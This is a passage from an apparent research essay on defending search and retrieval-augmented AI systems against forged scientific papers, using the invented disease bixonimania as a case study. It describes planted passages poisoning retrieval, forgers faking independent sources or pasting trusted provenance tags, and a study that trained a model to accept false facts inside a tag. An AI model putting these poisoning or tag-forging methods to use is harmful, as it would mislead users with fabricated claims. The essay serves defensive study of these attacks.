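Credibility scores can fail here too. CrAM gives a planted passage full weight if it has the highest score of the ten, and no genuine passage contradicts it because none mentions the disease. RA-RAG would find three sources in perfect agreement.

The model's own knowledge can sometimes replace the missing passages. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes Astute RAG, which has the model state what it learned in training and compares this with the retrieved documents. This could correct the chewing-gum answer, because many websites debunk the myth. It helps less with a disease the model has never encountered, although the unfamiliar name could serve as a warning. Another method, InstructRAG, has the model explain how each document supports the answer. This could draw attention to a sentence such as "this entire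 paper is made up", but only if the search tool returned that part.

If all the information about a disease comes from one group, a system could present it and tell the user so. This would be better than refusing to present a disease as established without three independent sources, which would also hide real discoveries that only one laboratory has reported.

### Looking for independent confirmation

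To give that warning, a search agent has to work out which pages share an origin. It can read laterally, as the fact-checkers in Wineburg and McGrew's study did, by leaving the page to see what others have written about the claim and its authors.

By the end of 2024, a search for bixonimania could turn up blog posts, two preprints and a paper in *Cureus*. Tracing the references leads back to a single source, though the results look like several kinds of evidence. The *Cureus* paper relied on a preprint for its information about the disease, and the detection preprint cited a Medium page from the same team. The name of the Medium account, "gptmanuscript", was another clue that the material was false.

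Besides checking references, an agent can look for other signs of a common origin, such as the same authors, the same unusual phrases, or registration dates close together, as in the burst of Zenodo uploads.

A lack of independent confirmation can be evidence against a claim. The detection preprint gave the disease a prevalence of 1 in 90,000, which would mean about 90,000 patients worldwide. Doctors with no connection to the authors should have described some of them. Suppose a real disease that common had a 95% chance of at least one independent report, and an invented one had a 1% chance. Finding no such report would lower the probability that the disease is real from 50% to about 5%. For a discovery announced last week, a lack of reports would be very weak evidence, because other doctors would have had little time to publish any.

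To get past this check, a forger has to create apparently unrelated authors and websites or fool real researchers. Both are possible, since the Pravda network runs many websites and the *Cureus* authors cited the hoax in good faith. But both take more effort than registering a DOI, and the forger can't stop others from publishing a correction. After *Nature* reported the hoax, several AI systems began to correct their answers.

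Evidence that current agents can do this well is limited. The best tool that Labenbacher and colleagues tested in 2025 mishandled nearly half of the retracted papers, and a retraction notice should be easier to find than a hidden common origin. Chandra and colleagues reported that letting their scoring model retrieve other documents improved its R², a measure of fit, by 8% in cases with little evidence. The gain was modest, and the model was much smaller than those behind today's agents.

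A direct test would give agents two sets of claims, with five web pages supporting each claim. In one set, all five pages would repeat a single study, while in the other they would report five separate studies. An agent that reads laterally should be much more confident about the second set. Adding references and DOIs to half the pages in each set would show whether these markers still affected its judgement.

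### Training models to discount weak markers

Developers can also try to keep false papers out of the training data, but their filters have the same weaknesses as the checks above. Many quality filters judge style, and pages rewritten to read like encyclopaedia entries already get past them more often. Removing retracted papers works only if the retraction comes before training. A model trained in 2025 could have learned from the trial preprint, whereas a retrieval system can drop a paper as soon as the server withdraws it.

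The search component can be trained too. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, cites work that made retrieval more robust by training on carefully chosen hard negatives, which are examples that closely resemble a good result but are not one. Forged papers remain difficult because they may answer the question directly and differ from a good result only in being false.

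Another option is a provenance tag, a label that identifies the source of each training document. The experiments on learning suggest that the tag should come before the text, because the effect that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found weakened or vanished when the tag came afterwards. They also suggest that other training texts need to show what the tag means. Slocum and colleagues put warnings on false documents without including such texts, and the warnings did little to stop the model learning plausible claims.

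The developer must write the tags from its own records and remove any imitations from the documents, or a forger could paste in the trusted tag. Sutradhar and Roger showed the danger by training a model to accept almost any false fact that appeared in a particular tag. A model can also trust a genuine tag too much. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the model followed a usually reliable tag even when it was wrong.

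A more direct approach is to teach the model that a marker is uninformative. Developers could write true and false claims both with and without references, a DOI and a journal name, then reward the model for judging each claim correctly. Markers would be equally common on true and false claims, so relying on them would not improve the model's score. Schuster and colleagues used a related method to make a model ignore repeated documents, and Li and colleagues reversed a preference for newspaper style by changing which style the other texts supported.

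This defence is hard for a forger to get past, because adding scholarly markers no longer helps. But it teaches the model to treat those markers correctly only if they are equally uninformative in the documents it later reads.

### The cost of trusting too little

Ignoring a useful marker also leads to mistakes. When 60% of true documents and 20% of false ones have markers, as in the earlier example, a reader who accepts only marked documents is right 70% of the time. A reader who ignores markers and has no other evidence is right half the time. Even after the forgery in that example, the first reader does no worse than the second. With no other evidence, ignoring markers is better only if they become more common on false documents than on true ones.

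Some markers are still informative. For example, no journal with an official impact factor appointed the invented editor Anna Szust, while many on Beall's list did. A model that ignored which journal published a paper would lose that information.

Training can also make a model too likely to reject correct sources. When Li, Chu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to resist misleading statements, its score rose 49 points when the source was wrong but fell 27 when the source was right. The training therefore improves the overall score only if the source is wrong in more than about 36% of the cases where it and the model disagree and one of them is right. The rate might be that high in a collection full of planted documents, but it should be far lower in a well-kept medical library.

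Limiting each document's influence can make answers worse even when nobody has planted a false document. RobustRAG's keyword method lowered Mistral 7B's score for writing short biographies from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. Details that appear in only one passage are easily lost, and they may be the ones the reader wants.

Strict rules most often exclude sound work when its authors are unfamiliar. A system that accepts only well-known journals would reject a good study in a small regional journal, and RA-RAG has no track record to use when judging a new source. A model trained to distrust prestige could make the opposite mistake and favour obscure papers that don't deserve it. Forgers could exploit that by leaving out signs of prestige, which is as easy as adding them.

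Treating an unverified marker as missing would be fairer than treating it as a sign of fraud. If a system can't find a paper's journal, it can give the paper the same weight as an unmarked page with the same content. It could still count an impact factor in a paper's favour if Clarivate's records confirm it, and ignore one that appears only on the journal's website. An invented reference, however, justifies a closer look at the rest of the paper, because someone had to put it there.
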